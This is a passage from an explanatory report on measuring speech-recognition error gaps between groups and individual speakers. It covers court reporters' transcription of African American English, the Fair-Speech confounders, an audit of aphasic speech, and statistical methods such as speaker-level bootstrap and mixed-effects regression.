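Human transcripts of African American English differ more from one another. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares four human transcripts of the same recordings and finds differences of 10% to 20% between them. Some of these differences are stylistic, since some transcribers leave out hesitations and repetitions.

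Court reporters have the same difficulty, and their errors can affect a trial. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying while black*, tested Philadelphia court reporters. According to the lead author's summary, Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, the 27 reporters had to be certified as 95% accurate, but they transcribed only 82.9% of words and 59.5% of sentences in African American English correctly. In 31% of cases, their transcripts changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it.

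These results don't show that African American English is inherently hard to understand. The certification doesn't test whether reporters can transcribe nonstandard dialects, so many may lack practice. A recogniser trained on too little of the dialect has a similar problem, and doing no worse than a court reporter would be a poor standard for it. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) found that human and AI transcription services both made more mistakes with Black English than with Standard American English. The mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally important ways.

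In other cases, a speaker's background affects software more than it affects human listeners, as with the English learners tested on Siri and Google Assistant. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* describes a test of four recognisers on second-language English in background noise. Only one, a large version of Whisper, matched or beat human listeners, and only when the noise was fairly low.

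Whether a speech recognizer does better than human listeners can differ even between people with the same condition. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* reports a pilot with three dysarthric patients in which Whisper did better than most untrained listeners with one patient and worse than all of them with another's sentences. The listeners were not native speakers of English, so native listeners might have done better.

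Developers could publish human listeners' error rates alongside the recogniser's. For a fair comparison, the listeners should know the dialect or accent. Suppose the recogniser's error rates are 6% for one group and 20% for another. If the listeners' rates are 3% and 10%, the recogniser makes twice as many errors as people do for both groups. If the listeners' rates are 3% and 4%, the recogniser has a particular problem with the second group, for which it makes five times as many errors as people do. In either case, a person whose captions have a 20% error rate needs to know that before relying on them.

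### The same error rate can mean different things

Error rates by group have the same faults as WER when they are calculated with it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that WER assumes a single correct transcript, usually in standard spelling and a prestigious variety of the language. WER can also understate the harm of errors in a tonal language, where a transcript may have the right consonants and vowels but the wrong word, because pitch can change a word's meaning. The paper recommends counting tone errors separately.

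WER can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. Gatere's Kikuyu recogniser had a WER of 43%, but its character error rate was only 7.8% when the scoring ignored spaces. Many of its "wrong" words were therefore nearly right, or were joined or split differently from the reference. A buyer who compared this WER with one for English would overestimate the difference in quality. Comparisons between groups that speak the same language are safer, although dialects can cause the same problem. An overall WER has all these faults too, and they are harder to notice because it mixes the groups together.

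### Many figures, selective reporting and rankings

The more error rates a report gives, the easier it is to find one that supports a particular story. A company can advertise only the accents it handles best, and a critic can quote only the worst result. Gaps can also appear by chance. If a recogniser is equally accurate for every group and a researcher runs 20 independent tests for gaps at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

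Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory tests, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory tests, which check a hypothesis stated in advance. They consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory. A developer could search for problems across many small groups, then choose a few important groups for a new test and publish all the results. Fixing the groups, recordings and text normalisation before the new test would leave the developer much less room to choose them for the results they produce.

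A company that publishes only an overall rate can still cherry-pick by choosing an easy test set, such as audiobooks, on which even wav2vec 2.0 does well. It can also choose a flattering measure. Accuracies of 95% and 90% look similar, but the second means twice as many errors. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card's reliability depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and recommend outside audits as well.

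Another complaint is that separate error rates for each group don't rank the recognisers, though a leaderboard needs a ranking and a buyer has to pick one recogniser. If one is better for children and another for adults, the group rates don't determine which is better overall.

*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) ranks recognisers by a single score that combines accuracy and fairness. The ranking mostly follows WER, but a large enough fairness problem can outweigh a slightly lower error rate. The benchmark also rates Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model, well for fairness despite its WER. Any ranking by combined score depends on how much weight its designers give to fairness, and a school may want different weights from a call centre. A leaderboard can rank by a single score and print the group error rates next to it, so that users with other priorities can make their own comparison.

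### Equal rates can be worse for everyone

A developer who promises to narrow the gap in error rates between groups can do so by making recognition worse for the group that does best. A poor recogniser can also look fair because it performs about equally badly for every group.

Choosing the recogniser with the smaller gap between groups can make transcription worse for every group, as Patel and colleagues' results for Dutch conversation show. They compared the error rate for native adults on the telephone with the average for five other groups talking to a machine. The gap was 21.5 percentage points for their best recogniser and 1.6 for a small version of Whisper. Yet Whisper had a higher error rate for all six groups, including 54.1% for the native adults, compared with 19.9% for the other recogniser. The adults' recordings came from a different collection, so the gap partly reflects the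 task, but this doesn't affect the comparison of the two recognisers within each group.

This is a strong objection to judging recognisers by the gap alone, but publishing the group rates themselves would expose the problem immediately.

A developer could go further and refuse to release any version that raises any group's error rate. That rule would block the new model in the example with adults and children. It would also block a model that cut children's error rate by 20 percentage points and raised adults' by 0.1 points, which most people would consider a good trade. Someone has to judge such cases, and they need both groups' error rates to do it.

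## How can a gap between groups be measured reliably?

A reliable comparison of two groups needs at least a few dozen people in each, and hundreds if the gap is only a few percentage points. Researchers have to count each person as one piece of evidence, however many recordings that person made, and check whether the groups differ in other ways, such as dialect, task or microphone. Several published comparisons fail to meet one of these requirements, but the finding of a higher error rate for Black Americans is well supported.

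### Counting people instead of recordings

Recordings of one person resemble each other, so a statistical test that treats each recording as separate evidence will overstate the certainty of its result.

*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* uses simulated data to measure how often a test reports a gap between groups when none exists. A typical speaker in either group had an error rate of 5%, so any gap was due to chance. Each group had 5,000 utterances of ten words. At the usual 5% significance level, a valid test should report a gap in about 5% of trials.

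| Speakers per group | Error rate of a speaker one standard deviation above the middle | False alarms, ignoring speakers | False alarms, allowing for speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 times the typical rate | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 1.5 times | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.5 times | 42.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, the test that ignored speakers found a nonexistent gap in more than four trials out of ten.

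The simplest remedy is to calculate an error rate for each speaker first, as Herron and colleagues recommend. A group of 100 people then has 100 error rates, which a standard statistical test can compare with the other group's. Their formula averages each speaker's error rates over utterances, which gives short utterances too much weight. Dividing a speaker's total errors by their total words avoids this.

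### How many speakers are enough?

Herron and colleagues also derive the number of speakers, n, that each group needs:

n > 2(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The value of z<sub>α</sub> depends on how often the researcher will accept a false alarm, and z<sub>β</sub> depends on how often the test should detect a real gap.

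For a gap of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 15 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the calculation is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test, although Herron and colleagues call this test one-sided, meaning that it looks for a gap in one direction only. The one-sided value, 1.64, would give about 28 speakers. The larger number of speakers given by the two-sided value is safer, because researchers often can't be sure in advance which group will have more errors, as the conflicting results on women and men show.

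Halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers needed to detect it. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 140 people per group, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 880. These estimates are for error rates that vary a lot between speakers, as they do when a recogniser makes many errors. If the standard deviation between speakers were 5 points, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 2-point gap.

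Recording the same people for longer hardly reduces the number of speakers needed. If each speaker says 100 words and the recogniser gets 10% of them wrong, chance adds some noise to each speaker's error rate, which raises the required number of speakers from 35 to about 37. Even unlimited recordings would only bring that number back to 35, because the differences between speakers would remain.

By the same formula, a test with four speakers per group and a standard deviation of 15 points could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Scott and colleagues' groups in Washington State were that small, and their average gaps were only 5 to 8 points. Their speakers may have varied less than the 15 points assumed here, since they all read single words, but the study was still too small to measure such gaps well.

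### Putting a margin of error on the gap

A published gap should come with a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated studies. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, describe a way to calculate one that keeps each speaker's recordings together. They used it to compare two recognisers, but it also works for two groups:

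1. Draw speakers at random from each group until there are as many as in the original group. The same person can come up more than once, and some people won't come up at all.
2. Include all the recordings of each speaker drawn.
3. Calculate the gap between the two new groups.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The usual method computes confidence intervals by resampling single utterances. In Liu and Peng's simulations, when errors in related utterances were strongly correlated, these intervals contained the true difference in only 41% of trials. Resampling whole blocks of related utterances raised this to 96% and made the intervals more than three times as wide.

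The difference is smaller but still large on real recordings. In a collection of meetings, a new recogniser had an error rate 1.80 points lower than an old one. The usual interval for this improvement was 1.67 to 1.94 points. When Liu and Peng kept each speaker's utterances from a meeting together, the interval widened to 1.51 to 2.09 points. The new recogniser was clearly better either way, but if the improvement had been smaller, the wider interval might have included zero.

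When Ginjala and colleagues compared nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, they resampled single utterances rather than whole speakers to calculate their intervals, which are therefore too narrow. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, they report error rates of 8.13% to 8.70% for Black speakers and 2.57% to 3.05% for white speakers. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers. If individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is probably too high for such an accurate recogniser, the interval for the gap would be about 2 to 9 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is much less certain than the published intervals suggest.

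### Allowing for several influences at once

Averages and resampling deal with differences between speakers, but not with other differences between the groups. For that, researchers can use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* proposes a mixed-effects Poisson regression:

log(λ<sub>ij</sub>) = log(N<sub>ij</sub>) + μ<sub>f(i)</sub> + r<sub>i</sub> + θ·x<sub>ij</sub>

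- **λ<sub>ij</sub>** is the number of errors to expect in utterance j by speaker i. The actual number varies around it according to the Poisson distribution, a standard description of how counts vary by chance.
- **N<sub>ij</sub>** is the number of words in the reference transcript, so an utterance that is twice as long should have twice as many errors.
- **μ<sub>f(i)</sub>** is the effect of the speaker's group, which is what the researcher wants to know.
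- **r<sub>i</sub>** is the speaker's own deviation from the group. The model assumes that these deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide the curve is.
- **x<sub>ij</sub>** stands for anything else known about the speaker or the recording, such as age or noise, and **θ** for how much each of these matters.

Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects multiply. Suppose a group's typical error rate is 5%, one member's rate is 1.5 times that, and noise raises that by another 10%. The expected number of errors in a 20-word utterance is then 20 × 0.05 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65. If μ is 0.34 higher for one group than for another, that group's error rate is about 1.4 times as high, all else being equal.

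The Poisson distribution allows for more errors than spoken words, which can happen when a system inserts extra words. But it fits poorly when the output contains long repetition loops. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, updates the method by counting insertions separately. It models the other errors with a binomial distribution, which treats each spoken word as either right or wrong. A loop then distorts only the insertion part of the model.

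The 2021 paper uses the regression to compare women and men in the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. One has 40 speakers and the other, which is harder to recognise, has 33. The table shows men's error rate divided by women's, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Method | Easier recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring speakers | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) |
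| Allowing for speakers | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |
| Allowing for speakers and what they said | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |

The first row contains two statistically significant results that contradict each other. A study using only one of the test sets could have concluded that the recogniser was biased against women, or against men, depending on the set. Neither result remains significant once the regression accounts for differences between speakers, which may explain some of the conflicting findings on gender in the literature.

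These results don't show that women and men are recognised equally well. With so few speakers, the intervals include differences of 30% or more. In a later paper that tests Qwen2-Audio on the same recordings, Liu concludes from a similar result that speakers and sentences, not gender, largely explain the gaps. That fits the harder recordings, where the ratio fell from 1.16 to 1.02, but it is too strong a conclusion for the easier ones. There the ratio moved only from 0.72 to about 0.8, so men still had roughly a fifth fewer errors. The gap lost its significance mostly because the interval widened.

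Whether to adjust for differences in what people said depends on the question. A developer who wants to know if the recogniser handles some voices badly should compare similar sentences. But if a group's everyday grammar or vocabulary causes errors, adjusting for wording leaves out some of the errors its members get. Herron and colleagues make the same point about test sets in which everyone says similar things.

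### The case of Fair-Speech

A hidden difference between groups is called a confounder, and Meta's Fair-Speech dataset shows how misleading one can be. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands on mobile devices. The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language.

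Differences in wording may contribute to the gaps because, according to Veliche and colleagues, the speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words. Ginjala and colleagues write instead that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out such differences.

Veliche and colleagues' results for the second large version of Whisper include some surprises.

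| Attribute | Higher error rate | Lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Black: 9.5% | White: 4.0% |
| Gender | Men: 7.9% | Women: 3.9% |
| Age | 31–45: 7.5% | Other age bands: 3.7–4.6% |
| First language | English: 6.1% | Other: 3.8% |

Voices change little in middle age, so there is no obvious reason why speech from people aged 31 to 45 should be the hardest to recognise. The gap between men and women is much larger than in most studies, and native speakers are recognised less accurately than non-native ones. Herron and colleagues took these oddities as a sign that the groups differed in other ways.

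One such difference is that the men were much more likely than the women to be Black. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 10% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, regardless of gender. If half the men in a test are Black but only a tenth of the women, the error rate is 7% for men and 4.6% for women. The recogniser then appears less accurate for men, although gender has no effect on its error rate.

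Veliche and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression and estimated that one of Meta's own recognisers made 1.39 times as many errors for men as for women. But they tested one attribute at a time. The term for individual speakers makes the interval around the estimate suitably wide, but correcting for ethnicity would require including ethnicity and gender in the same regression.

Herron and colleagues reanalysed the collection with three recognisers: a medium-sized Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on English. They removed noisy recordings and extreme results, averaged the rest by speaker, and reproduced the published pattern. Then they compared only intersectional subgroups that differed in a single attribute. To study age, for example, they would compare Black women in different age bands who had the same first language and income.

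The gaps by age and gender were no longer statistically significant. Among people who shared the other attributes, men's error rates were sometimes much higher than women's and sometimes much lower. Only ethnicity still made a consistent difference. Black speakers had higher error rates than average, and white speakers had lower rates.

Herron and colleagues then grouped people only by ethnicity and first language, which left more speakers in each group. All three recognisers made more errors for Black native speakers of English than for any other group, which explains the odd result for first language. Among native speakers, White speakers had the lowest error rate, though the difference was not always significant.

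The gap for Black speakers is convincing because it remained under a very demanding comparison. The disappearance of the other gaps is weaker evidence, because a real gap could easily go undetected in such small subgroups. Four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and two language groups make 336 possible combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average.

Veliche and colleagues' figures also suggest that ethnicity can't explain the whole gap between men and women. Even if every Black speaker had been a man, differences in ethnic mix alone would produce error rates of only about 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women. The measured rates were 7.9% and 3.9%, and some of the Black speakers were women. Black men may have had especially high error rates, as they did in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews. Herron and colleagues' method could miss this because it averages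 over many combinations of attributes, only a few of which involve Black men.

A regression with all the attributes, and a term for being both Black and male, would test for an effect of that combination better than splitting 593 people into hundreds of subgroups. If a subgroup is too small even for a regression, researchers can merge it with similar ones. Herron and colleagues suggest merging the middle age bands, which loses little detail. They also put rare first languages into an "other" group, which provides enough speakers for a test but little information about any one language.

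Small subgroups also produce false extremes. In the reanalysis, Whisper had its highest error rate on a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders overall had a much lower error rate than Black speakers. Fair-Speech includes only 22 Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. A researcher who searches hundreds of subgroups for the worst one will often find a few unusual individuals, so the finding needs to be tested again with more people.

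### Checking the recordings

The recording setting can also be a confounder. According to Lin and colleagues, women in broadcast collections appear more often in formal, scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation. Comparing women and men in such a collection therefore partly means comparing scripted with spontaneous speech.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, checked whether noise could explain the ethnic gaps in Fair-Speech. They estimated how loud the voice was relative to background noise in each recording and adjusted the error rates for it. Error rates still differed significantly by ethnicity in all 34 tests, across different versions of Whisper. The ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates rose by 15% on average after the adjustment.

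Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the 34 tests all used the same 593 people and closely related recognisers, so they are much weaker evidence than 34 independent studies would be. The estimate also leaves out echo and distortion, which may differ between groups if some groups have worse phones.

The same paper adds evidence that developers need to test the compressed version people will run. Setting half of the connections in Whisper-large-v3 to zero raised its error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers but only 0.4 points for Asian speakers. Other ways of shrinking Whisper did less harm. Smaller models trained to imitate a larger one had narrower gaps than the original in 21 of 27 comparisons.

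### Choosing a measure of the gap

A researcher with reliable error rates for two groups can express the difference in several ways, and the choice can change which recogniser appears fairer. The table uses Ginjala and colleagues' results for Black and white speakers in Fair-Speech. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the share of words recognised correctly for Black speakers divided by the share for white speakers.

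| Recogniser | White | Black | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Max/min ratio | Ratio of words right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.79% | 8.45% | 5.7 points | 203% | 3.03 | 0.94 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 58% | 1.58 | 0.79 |

The relative gap is the max/min ratio minus 1, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. Both are smaller for wav2vec 2.0 than for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but the absolute gap is larger.

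Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio because it doesn't depend on the overall error level. But the ratio changes with whether one counts wrong words or right ones, and there is no neutral reason to prefer either count. Counted by right words, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is closer to equality, since 0.94 is nearer to 1 than 0.79.

The absolute gap is closest to what users experience. In a message of 100 words, a Black speaker would have to correct about 6 more words than a white speaker with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and about 15 more with wav2vec 2.0. The paper on shrunken models converts such gaps into time by assuming that each correction takes five seconds. By this measure, removing half of Whisper's connections raised the extra correction time for Black speakers, compared with Asian speakers, from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. The five seconds are a guess, but the gap more than doubles however long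 each correction takes.

A ratio is useful instead for checking whether an improvement has reduced every group's error rate by the same proportion. It becomes unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, because a drop from 1% to 0.5% doubles the ratio even if the other group's rate stays the same.

Comparing the highest error rate with the lowest also tends to exaggerate the gap when there are many groups. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of 10% for each of seven groups, and each measured rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 2.7 points on average, a ratio of about 1.3. The same recogniser will therefore look less fair when tested on a collection with more groups, or smaller ones.

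The choice of reference group also matters. Patel and colleagues trained a second Dutch recogniser on copies that were altered in other ways as well as in speed. When people read aloud, training on these copies lowered the error rate for four of the five groups tested and raised it by 0.3 points for the fifth. The table shows the average gap by four measures.

| Average gap | Without altered copies | With altered copies |
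|---|---|---|
| Points above the best of the five groups | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Points above native adults | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| Relative to the best of the five groups | 108% | 128% |
| Relative to native adults | 321% | 440% |

The gap hardly changed in percentage points but grew sharply in relative terms, because the reference groups had improved by a larger proportion. Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure with the best group as the reference. A fixed reference group is easier to follow over time, since the best group can change between versions.

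### An audit of speech with aphasia

*Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies many of these checks to speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia may struggle to find words, repeat themselves or use the wrong word. The study compares how services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI transcribed 321 speakers with aphasia and 216 speakers without a language disorder. The transcripts date from October 2023.

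All six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI was the most accurate, with error rates of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the others. Microsoft was the least accurate, with 17% and 9%. With this many speakers, a gap of 6 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Mei and colleagues then checked how much the result depended on their choices. Pooling all the words in a group gave error rates 4 to 9 points lower than averaging over recordings. The gaps between groups changed less, from 6–10 points to 6–12. The finding also held when the researchers compared matched sets of 1,224 recordings from each group, with similar ages, genders, education, ethnicity and background noise.

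Cleaning up the reference transcripts affected the services differently. The researchers tried four levels of clean-up, from removing only "um" to removing all word fragments and repetitions. At the fullest level, a sentence that began "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um" became "He wanted to, they were having a ball." The average error rates for people with aphasia stayed within 2 points of each other, but the ranking of the services could change. Amazon's service keeps fillers and fragments that most of the others leave out, so its error rate rises more when the reference transcript omits them.

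Mei and colleagues used the most thorough clean-up for their main results because all six people with aphasia they asked preferred it. Six is a very small sample, and a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery would need the repetitions that this clean-up removes. Still, the preference of those six people is a better basis for the choice than a software default.

Error rates varied widely among people with aphasia, which the group average hid. Averaged over the six services, the error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases. It reached 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe type. Whisper ranked third for the mildest type and last for global aphasia, so the best service depends on the patient.

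After a regression adjusted for age, gender, education, ethnicity, noise and pauses, the error rate for people with aphasia was still 6.6 points higher. Mei and colleagues recommend including pauses in such analyses, but this needs care, because pauses are often a result of aphasia. Silence took up 30% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 18% of the others. According to the regression, that difference adds nearly 3 points to the error rate. The 6.6-point figure excludes those points, so it measures only how much harder aphasic speech is to recognise when the pauses are the same. Someone with aphasia who wants to know how well a service will work for them needs the full gap, including the effect of pauses.

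The true gap may also be larger than these figures. The researchers left out every recording that contained an unintelligible word, and these recordings probably came mostly from people with severe aphasia. WER also gives little weight to invented text. Mei and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of which were of people with aphasia.

### A minimal report

A developer can fit the essential information about one comparison into a short table. The entries here are invented.

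| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Recogniser | Version 3.1, the compressed version for phones, in November 2026 |
| Recordings | Unscripted answers to prompts, on the speakers' own phones |
| Text normalisation | Removes punctuation and "um", keeps repeated words |
| Groups | 120 native and 110 non-native speakers, by their own description, with about 500 words each |
| Mean of speakers' error rates | Native 6.1%, non-native 9.4% |
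| Pooled error rates | Native 5.8%, non-native 8.9% |
| Absolute gap | 3.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 5.1 from resampling by speaker |
| Gap with other attributes held fixed | 2.7 points (0.9 to 4.5), allowing for age, gender and noise |
| Hallucinations | Native 0.2% of recordings, non-native 0.5% |
| Other comparisons | Two more, by age and gender, both chosen before the test and reported in full |

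## Why report individual speakers as well as groups?

Error rates can vary more within a group than between groups, so a group's average may describe few of its members. Error rates for individual speakers show how many people a recogniser serves badly, and how badly, even when nobody knows what those people have in common.

### Thirteen men from one group

In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Jessica Wormald and Lauren Harrington studied 13 young British men who would count as a single group in most tests. The men came from Bradford or Leicester. Nine had family roots in the Punjab, and four had what the researchers call an Anglo background. Each man wore his own microphone and chatted with another participant in a quiet room. The researchers transcribed about five minutes of each man's speech with CrisperWhisper, a version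 of Whisper that includes hesitations in its transcripts.

The average error rate was 9.88%, but no man had a rate close to that. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

| Speakers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nihal | 3.06% |
| Nine others | 6% to 8.5% |
| Jake and Andy | above 14% |
| Matthew | 32.39% |

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, counted 1,341 errors in the same 13 transcripts. Matthew's transcript had 399 of them, or 30%. Without him, the average error rate would be 8.0%.

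No single feature of the men's speech predicted their error rates. Adeep had the most disfluencies, 111 in five minutes, but his error rate was ordinary. Most of his disfluencies were "um" and "uh", which CrisperWhisper got right 93% of the time across the 13 men. It did much worse with repeated or broken-off words. Matthew had many of these, but so did Halim, whose error rate was below 8.5%. Speed didn't explain the errors either. Jake and Matthew spoke fastest, at 6.4 and 6.0 syllables per second, but Nihal was close behind at 5.7.

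Wormald and Harrington think several features together made Matthew hard to recognise. He spoke fast, articulated loosely, held his tongue far forward and often broke off mid-word. Nihal spoke almost as fast but articulated precisely. The explanation is plausible, but with only 13 men and this many features, some combination would probably fit the extreme cases by chance.

The researchers also conclude that Matthew's speech marks the limit of what anyone can reasonably expect from the system, and that the errors in transcribing him don't necessarily point to anything its developers could improve. That goes further than the evidence, because the study tested one recogniser, from 2024, and a newer one might do much better. The researchers understood Matthew well enough to write a reference transcript, so most of the information must have been in the recording.

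Group averages would have been a poor guide to the causes of the errors. The published error rates imply an average above 16% for the four Anglo men and below 7% for the nine Punjabi men. A developer who saw only those averages might collect more speech from Anglo men in the two cities. That could help Jake, whose errors the researchers link to his Bradford accent, in which "the" can be shortened or dropped. It would be less likely to help Andy and Matthew, whose errors the researchers attribute mainly to personal habits of articulation.

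The difference between Nihal and Matthew matters most for errors that a reader can't easily spot. According to Harrington and colleagues, 59% of the errors were substitutions, and about a quarter of those changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original. Such substitutions, like "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that", make up about one error in six. If that proportion were the same for every speaker, Nihal's transcript would contain about 5 of them and Matthew's about 60.

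All the error rates would be somewhat higher by the standard formula, which counts "some of us" for "summer's" as three errors, while the researchers counted it as one. The researchers also made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and found that they had missed several errors in the early rounds.

### Larger samples

A sample of thirteen men is too small to show how common a case like Matthew's is, but other studies have also found wide ranges. *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested a recogniser on German students speaking English at an upper intermediate to advanced level. Error rates averaged 18.4% for school pupils (range 8.4% to 34.7%) and 17.4% for university students (range 7.5% to 32.8%). Recognisers have improved a lot since then, so the averages are out of date, but in both groups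 the highest student's error rate was more than four times the lowest.

The largest recent study is Katkov and Liotta's *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, which covers more than 11,000 speaker labels in three English collections. VoxPopuli contains parliamentary speeches. The table gives the results for a small version of Whisper.

| Recordings | Speaker labels | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Share above 20% WER |
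|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 1,949 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Common Voice | 9,139 | 7.9% | 6.4% | 15.3% | 31.6% | 4.4% |
| VoxPopuli | 260 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 15.2% | 22.8% | 2.3% |

Whisper had a lower mean error rate on Common Voice than on VoxPopuli. But the 90th percentiles were almost the same, and very high error rates were about twice as common on Common Voice. Common Voice volunteers record with their own microphones in their own rooms, so equipment and noise may explain some of the extreme rates. A speaker label in Common Voice also doesn't always correspond to exactly one person.

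Larger versions of Whisper reduced errors for the worst-recognised speakers, but not by a larger proportion than for others. Among Common Voice speakers with enough recordings, the tenth that each version recognised worst had an error rate of 48.8% with the smallest version and 19.7% with the medium version. For the fifth recognised best, the rates were 7.8% and 2.6%. A report that gave only the medium version's overall rate of 6.9% would omit that one speaker in ten has a rate nearly three times as high.

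People with the same medical label can also have very different error rates. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on four people with severe dysarthria. Averaged over the services, one man had an error rate of 49.3% and another 77.5%. With AssemblyAI, the first man's rate was 36.3%, closer to the 27.5% for a man with moderate dysarthria than to the second man's 64.8%.

### Which figures to publish

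A developer can summarise speaker-level error rates in a few numbers. Suppose two recognisers transcribe the same ten people, with these invented error rates, each sorted from lowest to highest:

- Recogniser A: 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 15%, 40%
- Recogniser B: 8%, 8%, 9%, 9%, 10%, 10%, 11%, 11%, 12%, 12%

| Figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 6% | 10% |
| 90th percentile | 15% | 12% |
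| 95th percentile | 40% | 12% |
| Share of speakers above 10% WER | 20% | 40% |
| Share of speakers above 20% WER | 10% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 40% | 12% |

The means are equal, but A is better for most people and nearly useless for one. The median is the error rate a typical speaker can expect. The 90th percentile is the error rate that nine speakers in ten don't exceed, and the mean of the worst tenth shows how bad recognition is for the rest.

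The share of speakers whose error rate is above a threshold is the easiest figure to understand, but it depends heavily on the threshold. A looks better than B at 10% and worse at 20%. A developer should therefore choose the threshold before the test, based on what the transcripts are for.

With so few speakers, the high percentiles also depend on how the software calculates them. The table uses the ninth of the ten rates for the 90th percentile and the tenth for the 95th. Many programs interpolate between neighbouring values instead, which would give 17.5% and 28.75% for A. The mean of the worst tenth of the speakers is one person's error rate.

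Testing more speakers reduces this problem. A random sample of 13 people has about an even chance of including nobody from the hardest-to-recognise 5% of the population, and a sample needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even with 100 speakers, the measured 90th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the true 84th to the true 96th.

Standard test sets are often too small for analysing errors by speaker. The Finnish parliament collection has official test sets of five hours each, with 21 and 28 speakers. Virkkunen and colleagues considered five hours far too little for analysing errors, so they trained a separate recogniser on only 100 hours of speech and tested it on most of the remaining recordings, which total almost 3,000 hours. This gave them many more speakers, but the results are for a weaker recogniser, whose error rate on the development set was 22.6%,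 compared with 14.5% for one trained on the full collection.

### Whether to leave out extreme speakers

One unusual voice can distort a small group's average, so Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers consider leaving out extreme speakers. In their reanalysis of Fair-Speech, some speakers had average error rates above 100%, which they thought unlikely to reflect the recognisers' general behaviour. They removed speakers whose rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean (a z-score above 3).

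Excluding the speakers with the highest error rates makes sense when testing whether an accent or an age band makes a typical person harder to recognise, but it undercounts the people the recogniser fails.

Leaving out outlying speakers can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose two groups have 50 speakers each, and everyone has an error rate of 6% except one person in the first group and four in the second, who have a rate of 60%. The group means are 7.1% and 10.3%. A cut-off at three standard deviations removes all five people and leaves both means at 6%, even though members of the second group are four times as likely to get a useless transcript.

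The cut-off also can't work in very small groups, where one person distorts the average most. An extreme speaker raises the standard deviation as well as the mean, so in a group of n speakers the largest possible z-score is

(n − 1) / √n

The largest possible z-score among ten speakers is 2.85, so the cut-off will never exclude anyone if researchers apply it within a group of ten or fewer. Even the speaker with a 40% error rate in the example above has a z-score of only 2.7.

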